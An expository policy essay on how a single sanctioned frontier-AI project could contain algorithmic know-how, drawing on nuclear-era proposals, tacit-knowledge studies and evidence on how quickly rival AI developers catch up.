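# Containing algorithmic know-how and monitoring AI researchers under an exclusive development regime

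## A regime that allows only one frontier AI project

Under an exclusive development regime, the law allows only one project, called the sanctioned project, to advance frontier artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. No government has set up such a regime, and several companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete to build frontier models.

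People who propose a single project usually start from the competition among developers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a race among developers who want, or claim to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but who fear that rivals would overtake them. A single project would have no rivals. Experts dispute whether the danger from advanced AI justifies so drastic a remedy. Governments would also have to keep everyone outside the project from using algorithmic know-how, meaning the methods, recipes and practical skill that let a team train a capable model with given chips and data.

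### The atomic precedent

The idea is older than AI. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy, and the committee appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that letting nations develop atomic energy while relying on inspectors to enforce a ban on bombs would fail. Peaceful and military work used the same mines and plants, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and they would have to check where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science and fail to recognise a new kind of bomb factory.

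The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations instead. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material, and conduct all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could keep the safer work, such as medical tracers and small research reactors, under licence. The monopoly was meant to make enforcement easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to work out what its owner intends. A single AI project is attractive for the same reason, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation whatever its purpose.

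Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority's "sole and exclusive right" to research on atomic explosives and added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union refused. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, attributes this partly to the veto clause and to Soviet dislike of Western inspectors. The order of steps was another obstacle, since the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while Moscow's counter-proposal put disarmament first. The talks stalled. Soviet papers in the archive collection *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the matter closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even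 desirable. Because the plan was never adopted, the episode is evidence about how hard it is for rivals to agree on a monopoly, but not about how well a monopoly would work.

According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, Oppenheimer wanted control of nuclear weapons to rest on something other than secrecy. The planners of 1946 relied on uranium instead, because no amount of knowledge makes a bomb without it. Uranium proved a weaker basis for control than it had seemed, since by the 1950s prospectors had found it to be more plentiful than the planners believed. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received the narrower job of regulating and inspecting.

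### Proposals for AI

The closest AI counterpart is a consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which states would create by treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep each training run below a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would refuse larger jobs, and member states would control exports of AI chips.

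Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to be exclusive, safety-focused, highly secure and collective, with the benefits going to all members. Scientists would work in separate compartments under background checks and lifestyle monitoring, sign non-disclosure agreements with prison as a possible penalty, and accept a ban on similar work after they leave. The proposal's writers concede that a single centre could slow safety research, which probably gains from many competing groups, and that open membership is hard to reconcile with tight security. They do not address whether states would agree to the moratorium.

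They do maintain that secrets can last, given enough motivation and money, and cite the Manhattan Project, whose nature the US military hid from 1942 to 1946 while as many as 130,000 people worked on it. The example only partly supports their claim, because the military kept the secret from the American public but not from the Soviet Union. Summerscales recounts that the Soviets were building their own bomb with information from spies at Los Alamos.

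Later proposals vary the design. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computation and also gives it the task of preventing illegal development elsewhere. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares MAGIC with two similar proposals, Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory and an international joint AI lab from Duncan Cass-Beggs and others.

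A country could also try this alone. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a US government project and suggests it might use so much computing power that no one else in the country could train frontier models, even without a law against it. Foreign rivals could still continue, and might feel threatened. Because of that worry, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of the United States and its allies as a middle course, less secure than a national project but more secure than a company.

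A general halt differs from this regime because it authorises no frontier project. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition under an executive council of the United States and China, each with a veto. The agreement would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing one. New runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using today's models.

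| Proposal | Where the single lab's monopoly begins | Where everyone must stop |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ FLOP | no fixed limit |
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory (Bilge) | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| International joint AI lab (Cass-Beggs and others) | above a "tolerable" level of risk | above an "unacceptable" level, until adequate safeguards exist |
| MIRI's draft halt | no such lab | 10²⁴ FLOP |

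MIRI's draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. An exclusive regime would need the same controls, since they apply to everyone who is not supposed to advance the frontier. The halt could also become an exclusive regime. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, and Finke, who studies that way of ending the halt, assumes that all other developers would remain under the old limits. Finke doubts that states would hurry to start such a project, because it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any one of its members.

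The choice between a halt and a single sanctioned project also affects how much know-how must be contained. An effective halt keeps the stock of dangerous knowledge roughly constant, while a sanctioned project keeps adding to it, and the project's staff still have that new knowledge when they leave work each day.

### Chips, data and algorithms

Building a frontier model requires data, an architecture and computing power. The data is mostly text and computer code. The architecture is the mathematical structure that turns an input into an output, and it contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called model weights. In pre-training, thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights to reduce that error, and repeat. Post-training then adjusts the weights further for particular tasks, for instance by rewarding good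 answers. Running the finished model is called inference.

Algorithms are the methods that govern all of this. Scher and colleagues define them broadly for their treaty to include architectures, the rules for adjusting weights, ways of dividing the work among chips, and the selection and generation of data. Data, the second input, is therefore partly know-how too. A rival can collect raw text from the internet, but a good way to filter it is harder to get.

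Chips are the easiest of the three to police. They are physical objects, a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and a frontier training run may need 10,000 or 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). MIRI's draft would therefore bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

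Better algorithms would weaken this limit over time. One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 63 million seconds, or two years without a pause, and few cheats would wait that long. But suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the low end of the estimates that Barnett cites. After three years, the same model needs one twenty-seventh of the computation, and the same sixteen chips finish it in 27 days.

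Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the computation limit as algorithms improve. This works for a while, but each reduction brings smaller groups of chips under surveillance. Scher and colleagues expect the limit eventually to reach ordinary consumer computers, which they doubt anyone could monitor and think nobody should. They therefore argue for restricting research as well, because better algorithms would keep raising capabilities if governments limited only chips. Barnett thinks some research limits are likely to be necessary if governments want to hold AI back for more than a few months, so a shorter pause might need only limits on chips.

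The atomic analogy fails here. The laws of physics made uranium indispensable to atomic energy, and Barnard and colleagues expected no discovery to change that. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum amount of computation that a capable model requires.

### What carries the know-how

Know-how and its products leave a laboratory in several forms, which call for different controls. Papers carry ideas and results to any reader with the skill to use them. Companies and smaller groups still publish work on efficient training across scattered chips, as Barnett points out, and these methods would help someone evade a limit on large clusters. Code is more complete because it sets out the method in a form that a machine can run. It can also be copied exactly, though a team with different equipment may have to rework it.

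Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, perhaps on only a few chips, without understanding how it was trained. The weights of the leading openly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Training spreads copies over many chips and saves more along the way, so in Barnett's assessment no government could currently prove to another that it had deleted them all. People can learn little from most weights about the methods used to produce them. A model that can do AI research is an exception, because a stolen copy could develop better algorithms for the thief.

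Much of the skill that researchers carry is tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing and by working with others, and which written instructions do not fully convey. The closing section of the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report on atomic energy separates theory, which passes "by word of mouth, by formula, or by written note", from experience that came only with actually making weapons. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed to open negotiations might save a capable nation as much as one year out of five. The nation would spend the remaining time building plants and learning to run them.

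A government can classify a paper or lock up a disk, but researchers who change employer or emigrate take their knowledge with them, and border checks cannot detect it. Researchers can also reach a secret result independently, which is known as rediscovery. Any rule on where researchers may work, travel or speak restricts the rights of people who may have done nothing wrong, and some of them will move to states that refuse to cooperate.

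Know-how spreads more slowly through people than through files, because a researcher works in one laboratory at a time and needs years to train successors. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. Barnett infers that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing, though monitors would lose some of this advantage if AI systems took over the research.

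The 1946 atomic planners thought that nobody could contain know-how for long once others had published it or remembered it. They expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years and designed a system that would eventually have no atomic secrets left to keep. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, argued that nuclear knowledge consisted of facts about nature and that hiding it would only drive the Soviet Union to build a bomb in secret. The planners could let the knowledge spread because they meant to control the uranium. An exclusive AI regime could fall back only on controlling chips, and that barrier weakens each time somebody outside learns a better algorithm. The regime would therefore have to contain at least some of the know-how, which is possible only for the part that has not already spread.

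## Sorting what is published, what is secret and what only teams can do

A government that wants to contain algorithmic know-how first has to find out how much of it is still secret. It can list the steps of a frontier training run and sort them into three groups. The first group covers steps that a competent outside team could carry out from public documents. It is too late to keep these secret. The second covers steps the team could carry out only if it had the laboratory's code, settings and written instructions. This knowledge is still secret, but a single leak of those files could reveal it. The third covers steps the team could not carry out even with the files. These depend on tacit knowledge, so the team would need people who have done the work before.

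The table applies these questions to six steps. Large-cluster engineering means keeping thousands of chips working together on one model, and reinforcement learning means rewarding a model for good answers. Most steps fall into more than one category. The entries are judgements, and those in the last column are the least certain.

| Step | Published | Secret but easily stated | Dependent on tacit knowledge |
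|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | general ways to collect and filter text | sources, proportions and filters | a sense of which data will help |
| Architecture | the basic design and many variants | the newest changes in closed laboratories | little |
| Scaling choices | formulas linking size to performance | the size and computation of each leading model | knowing when small trials mislead |
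| Large-cluster engineering | some methods and software | settings for a particular cluster | finding faults at full scale |
| Reinforcement learning | the basic method | tasks, rewards and their proportions | noticing when training goes wrong |
| Evaluation | scores and many tests | private tests | deciding what a score means |

### What developers still disclose

Architecture is the hardest item to keep secret. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a published design, and a developer that releases a model's weights must also release its architecture, because nobody could run the weights without it.

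Scaling choices are an example of a secret that is easy to state. Researchers have published scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a public rule to estimate a run's computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Anyone who learns the number of weights and tokens can therefore estimate the size of the run.

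Companies have become less willing to share such numbers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of public disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Changes in the indicators and in the companies scored may explain part of the fall, but some developers did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Training data and training computation were among the most opaque subjects. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the largest open-weight developers, averaged only 30. The index also covers subjects such as a model's economic effects, so a low score is only a rough sign of technical secrecy.

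The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that companies usually limit what they reveal about how they acquire and process data. A list of sources and filters would fit in a short document, which makes it valuable to a spy. DeepSeek published its method for training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning in January 2025, but a rival would still have to assemble good tasks and rewards. Wan and colleagues observe that data generated for reinforcement learning is drawing attention away from internet text, so the data a rival can collect may now matter less. Companies readily publish evaluation scores but seldom give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

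Large-cluster engineering is the know-how most likely to be tacit, although the evidence is indirect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives several reasons why a leading company's innovations may not spread, one being that some are specific to its own combination of models, hardware and supporting software. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences inside single companies: after adjusting for computation and release date, models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. A company's teams can presumably draw on much the same files, which suggests that files alone do not guarantee a good result, although some of the gap must come from models built for different purposes.

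### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge comes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They define explicit knowledge, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy impersonally. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has formulated this way, and perhaps nobody can. The "perhaps" matters for containment, because a laboratory could write down some of its unwritten skill if it had a reason to.

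*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design stopped and nobody trained successors, the skill would die with the people who held it. Later builders would have the documents but would still have to reinvent much of the weapon. The full study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), suggests that a gap in design work of about two generations would be long enough for this to happen.

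During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Eugene Wigner told his colleague Edward Teller that building the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the added work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks and detonating them almost simultaneously.

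MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet counted a prediction as good if the measured explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on judgement to know which parts of a program to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and the country had perhaps fifty good ones in the late 1980s. One designer tried to write a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Designers had a motive to stress judgement, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have gained from doing so.

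Comparing national nuclear programmes tests the claim against history. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

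When Britain began its own bomb in 1947, it had experienced people as well as information. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had ended the collaboration, and they had left their written records behind, so they compiled a working manual from memory, with help from Fuchs, who had secretly taken papers. They could list the components and explain the principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Nobody found a way to stop the explosive lenses shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The team changed the design twice and tested a bomb in October 1952. Early plans had called for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, but by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

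Britain's veterans took five years to build an atomic bomb, while the Soviet team, working from documents alone, took four. This counts against any simple rule that veterans are more useful than documents. But Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while Britain had fewer resources for making plutonium and its other agencies were slow to release skilled staff. A veteran also knows only the part of the work he did, which is a reason to watch whole teams more closely than single departures.

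Later cases show the same difficulty. According to American officials, Pakistan needed several years to master the implosion mechanism despite having a proven Chinese design. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and measuring equipment from Western companies but was short of skilled staff, and it had not settled on a practical design by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the length of these programmes is weak evidence about the difficulty of design alone, because every country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than it had, so tacit knowledge may matter most for the first weapon.

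MacKenzie and Spinardi give three further reasons for caution. Later builders know that a bomb can be built and can concentrate on methods that worked. They can learn related skills elsewhere, for example in nuclear power plants. And a crude weapon might need much less skill. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the American laboratory at Livermore explored this possibility by having three physicists new to the subject design a bomb from unclassified material. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows events down. They suggest that after a long enough gap, intelligence agencies might detect an attempt at reinvention before it succeeded, especially if the builders also had to produce new uranium or plutonium.

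### Lasers and a lost material

The difficulty of learning a technique is easier to see outside weapons work. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of the seven British laboratories he found trying to build a new gas laser in 1971. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970 after keeping it classified for two years. The device was small and cost at most a few thousand pounds, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in days. Several of the people Collins interviewed had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. Laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and staff transfers, and often had to go back for more help.

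The experts could not always pass on what mattered, because they did not fully understand the laser themselves. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, thought it had to machine them very precisely, and could not do it. Another filed them roughly to shape, and an American group used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Scientists also held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for others to repeat it. AI companies' technical reports may do the same. However, Collins did not claim that building from documents was impossible, and two European laboratories had been at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version.

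The United States then had the same problem with its own weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 submarine warhead, after production had stopped and the main plant had been dismantled. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found that NNSA had kept few records and that almost all the expert staff had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, and the problems cost $69 million.

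Bad management was also partly to blame. The new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA underused a pilot plant that could have provided practice. In its reply, which appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe but conceded that the departures complicated the work. It said the new material was at least as good as the old. A rich state with surviving documents and some of the old equipment thus regained the ability within a few years. Fogbank shows that neglect can erode know-how, but it also suggests that a determined government would recover it.

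### How far AI resembles a bomb or a laser

Software removes several of these obstacles. A copy of a training program is identical to the original, whereas batches of explosive vary. Nuclear tests were few and expensive, and designers could not put instruments inside the bomb where they most wanted measurements. AI researchers can record what happens throughout a run, change one setting, and repeat a small experiment within hours, so an outsider can find a mistake far sooner than the British laser builders did. Much of the unwritten skill in an AI laboratory probably also leaves traces in code comments, messages and logs of failed runs, so a thief who took all of these would get more information than Fuchs could take.

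The comparison holds better for the largest runs. A team cannot repeat a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks as easily as a small trial, and some faults appear only at full scale, when particular chips, network links and software interact. Staff learn to recognise these faults by working on such clusters. By controlling large clusters, the regime would deny this practice to everyone outside the single authorised project, and their skills would decay without it. The bomb makers' governments lacked this advantage. Companies could still gain related experience by running models for many users or doing scientific work on supercomputers, much as nuclear power plants trained people who could help with bombs.

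Shared software tools weaken the barrier further, since they turn skills that a team once needed into programs that anybody can run. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "black boxing", and their main test of it is Iraq's purchases. Those purchases did not make up for Iraq's shortage of skilled people, but much of what it bought was equipment that its staff still had to combine with their own chemistry and metalwork. An AI team that obtains a complete and suitable set of software has less left to work out.

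### Which items are worth containing

Keeping a method secret is most useful when the method would make a large difference to people with few chips. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training computation, release period and developer. At the frontier, computation explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The computation used to train the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were worth a 7.5-fold increase. Methods mattered much more among smaller models. The computation that major developers needed for a modest score of 15 per cent fell fifty-fold, and secret and shared methods contributed about equally.

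An exclusive regime would limit outsiders' chips, putting them in the position of the small-model builders. If secret methods account for half of a fifty-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, they provide about a sevenfold gain. An outsider who learned them could match an earlier run of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a permitted run of 10²⁴. The sevenfold figure is rough because the data end in early 2025 and the rule for estimating computation probably misses most reinforcement learning, which has since become more important.

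The first priority would therefore be the compact recipes that make small models better: data selection, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards, and unpublished changes to architecture or training. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have studied how to protect such algorithmic insights. They are also the easiest to lose, because a departing researcher can remember the main idea of one, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law do not stop general expertise from moving with staff. Training data also affects safety. Filtering it can keep a model from learning about biological weapons, for example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that outside researchers and auditors cannot easily judge such effects when developers say little about their data. The regime would therefore need inspectors with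 access to the recipes.

Containing skill with large clusters is a lower priority against small groups, who have no cluster to use it on. It matters against a rival state with thousands of hidden chips, where the people who have the skill are a better target for controls than documents. Published architectures and scaling laws are not worth trying to contain. Evaluation methods should mostly stay public, since they help outsiders judge the sanctioned project and do comparatively little to help anyone build a model.

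Keeping every private recipe secret would only slow outsiders down. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* models how developers with modest computing power catch up with the leaders. It finds that secrecy could slow them substantially, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the whole field shares some progress in methods.

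## Judging how soon others will rediscover a secret

Keeping a recipe secret is worthwhile only until an outsider works it out independently. Nobody can know in advance when this will happen, but several past cases give some idea of how long capable people need. The best documented is an experiment that an American weapons laboratory ran in the 1960s.

### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever states would get the bomb next. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began an experiment to test whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb without secret information. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) is the official account.

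David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both new PhDs, began working half time on the project in May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army research associate, joined full time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory wanted people who knew little about the subject. Selden recalled that all he knew about explosives was that TNT was the name of one. Dobson had worked on atomic physics, Pipkorn on solids and Selden on liquid helium.

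The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could use anything in the open literature. They still needed security clearances because American law treats nuclear weapons information, including what they wrote in their own notebooks, as secret from the moment anyone produces it. All discussion of the design with the supervising committee had to be in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. The committee volunteered nothing. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares it to a New Englander who answers yes when a tourist driving away from Boston asks whether the road goes there. Dobson and Selden kept a record of possible leaks. When a colleague began to talk about hydrogen bombs, Dobson cut him off and left.

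When the physicists wanted a test, they sent a written description of it through an intermediary. Laboratory staff worked out the result, usually by calculation, and sent back a written answer that relied only on published techniques. The physicists could also ask for computer time. They were to assume that a workshop could make any material into any shape, so the exercise excluded manufacturing.

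The three later divided their progress into phases. In the first, they came to understand the basic concepts about as well as a published 1960 study had explained them. In the second, they quantified these concepts, and by December 1965 they had a complete early design. In the third, which lasted through 1966, they learned to calculate how a design would behave and revised theirs. They had not planned this last phase. In late 1965 they expected to finish in a month or two, and they later wrote that they would have submitted a design then had they known how long the rest would take. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the design on paper and gave the team a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". The project took three person-years, almost half of it spent on reports and documentation.

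### Did the design work?

Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, took the Nth Country Experiment as proof that three newcomers could design a working bomb. But in the official account, two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked the design with computer programs that the team did not have and got different results. They thought the team's confidence in the expected explosive power was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence of success. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he guessed that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, because three young physicists would not have had all the necessary skills.

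The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, published records that weaken part of that argument. They include a heavily censored report on the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to officials after the test, and a State Department notice of one briefing. Frank told the audiences that the team's success and its use of only open sources were unclassified. The State Department notice referred to "a workable nuclear weapons design", whereas Wellerstein, writing years earlier, had found no sign that anyone except the designers thought the design would work.

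The new records still do not show what the laboratory counted as success, because the censors removed the results. The best-known verdict is Dobson's recollection, told to a journalist decades later, that Frank had put the explosion on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. In that account the designers heard nothing until after their last briefing, but according to Frank's 1967 report, they received the test results that spring. The design would probably have exploded, but how powerfully is unknown.

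Somebody at one briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank thought not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

So by the mid-1960s good physicists with a library and access to computers could work out the principles of a bomb, and keeping those principles secret no longer did much to stop a state that could employ such people. But the experiment was a single trial, and it left out the steps that had delayed Britain and the Soviet Union. The team did not have to build or explode anything, or make bomb material, for which the 1967 report estimated costs of about $60 million for plant and $10 million a year for operation.

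Like the later builders whom MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, the team also knew that a bomb was possible. Dobson called this "the big advantage" over the wartime scientists, according to Nautilus. The three person-years are therefore a guide only to how soon outsiders will rediscover a secret they already know exists. Even then it is an imperfect guide, because the team could also draw on the twenty years of physics published since 1945.

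### A student paper and the Soviet hydrogen bomb

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had less time and help. In 1976 he wrote a paper on designing an atomic bomb from public documents, and his adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave it an A, but the grade did not show that the design would work. Wellerstein recalls that critics doubted Phillips's design, and a similar one by Dimitri Rotow, for the same reason he doubts the Livermore one. American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations because they had checked them against thousands of explosions, which an amateur cannot do. Phillips's paper is good evidence that the general principles had spread, but not that anyone could have built a bomb from it.

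The Livermore team saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. The Soviet Union did test, and historians still disagree about how much of its hydrogen bomb design was its own.

The Soviet Union developed two hydrogen bomb designs. The first exploded in August 1953 with the force of almost half a megaton of TNT, about 20 times the power of the Nagasaki bomb, according to Wellerstein and Geist (2017), *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. The Soviet fission bomb had been a copy of the American one, but Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* finds no serious doubt that this device was an original invention, based on ideas of Andrei Sakharov and Vitaly Ginzburg. American experts have tended to belittle it. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe attributed no more than 20 per cent of its power to fusion and denied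 that it was a "true" hydrogen bomb.

The origin of the second design, which could be made much more powerful, is disputed. The Soviet Union tested it on 22 November 1955, three years after the United States first tested a bomb of that kind. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* dates the idea to shortly after the American "Bravo" test of March 1954. Sakharov called it the "Third Idea" and described its origin so oddly that historians have proposed quite different explanations. A 2008 book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman credited a spy at Los Alamos. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating.

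*Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), a history by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov, acknowledges that espionage helped early Soviet theory but argues that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas independently. Goncharov had worked in Sakharov's group and had some reason to stress its originality. But there is evidence that stolen information was not enough. Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow American plans containing an early form of the idea behind the successful design, yet Soviet physicists did not reach that design any sooner. They may have had the idea for years without seeing its importance.

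Even if no spy supplied the Third Idea, the Soviet physicists knew by the spring of 1954 that the Americans had a far more powerful bomb than theirs, and a state laboratory was working full time to match it. Their case is probably the fairest comparison for an AI secret that a rival government wants badly, and the American secret lasted about three years. The American government still guarded the idea for decades, and in 1979 sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from describing it, although four other countries had tested such bombs by 1968.

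### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

AI developers have caught up with one another much faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its weights and an account of the training method.

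*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that several laboratories besides DeepSeek followed o1 within months, some using several times less computation. It estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times that. It also mentions a rumour that Anthropic, another leading American developer, had reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. These intervals are counted from the announcement, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier, so the secret was older than they suggest.

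A case from biology comes closer to rediscovery in the strict sense. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and within seven months of its release a small academic team had nearly matched it with a model called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture but few of the details, which DeepMind published only on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold was less accurate, scoring about 80 per cent on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success persuades others that the effort is worthwhile.

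### How far open-weight models trail

The most regular evidence on AI comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers usually take the best such model's score on a set of tests and check how long ago a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a combined index of test scores. Epoch AI has its own index, and its *Open-weight models* collects its narrower comparisons, including one on the visual reasoning needed to assemble furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compare skill in computer hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI,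 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, partly with tests that are not public.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | combined test scores | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | combined test scores | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
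| Epoch AI, September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | five fields | about 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models*, which covers 17 tests, similarly found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer gaps probably reflect general ability more accurately.

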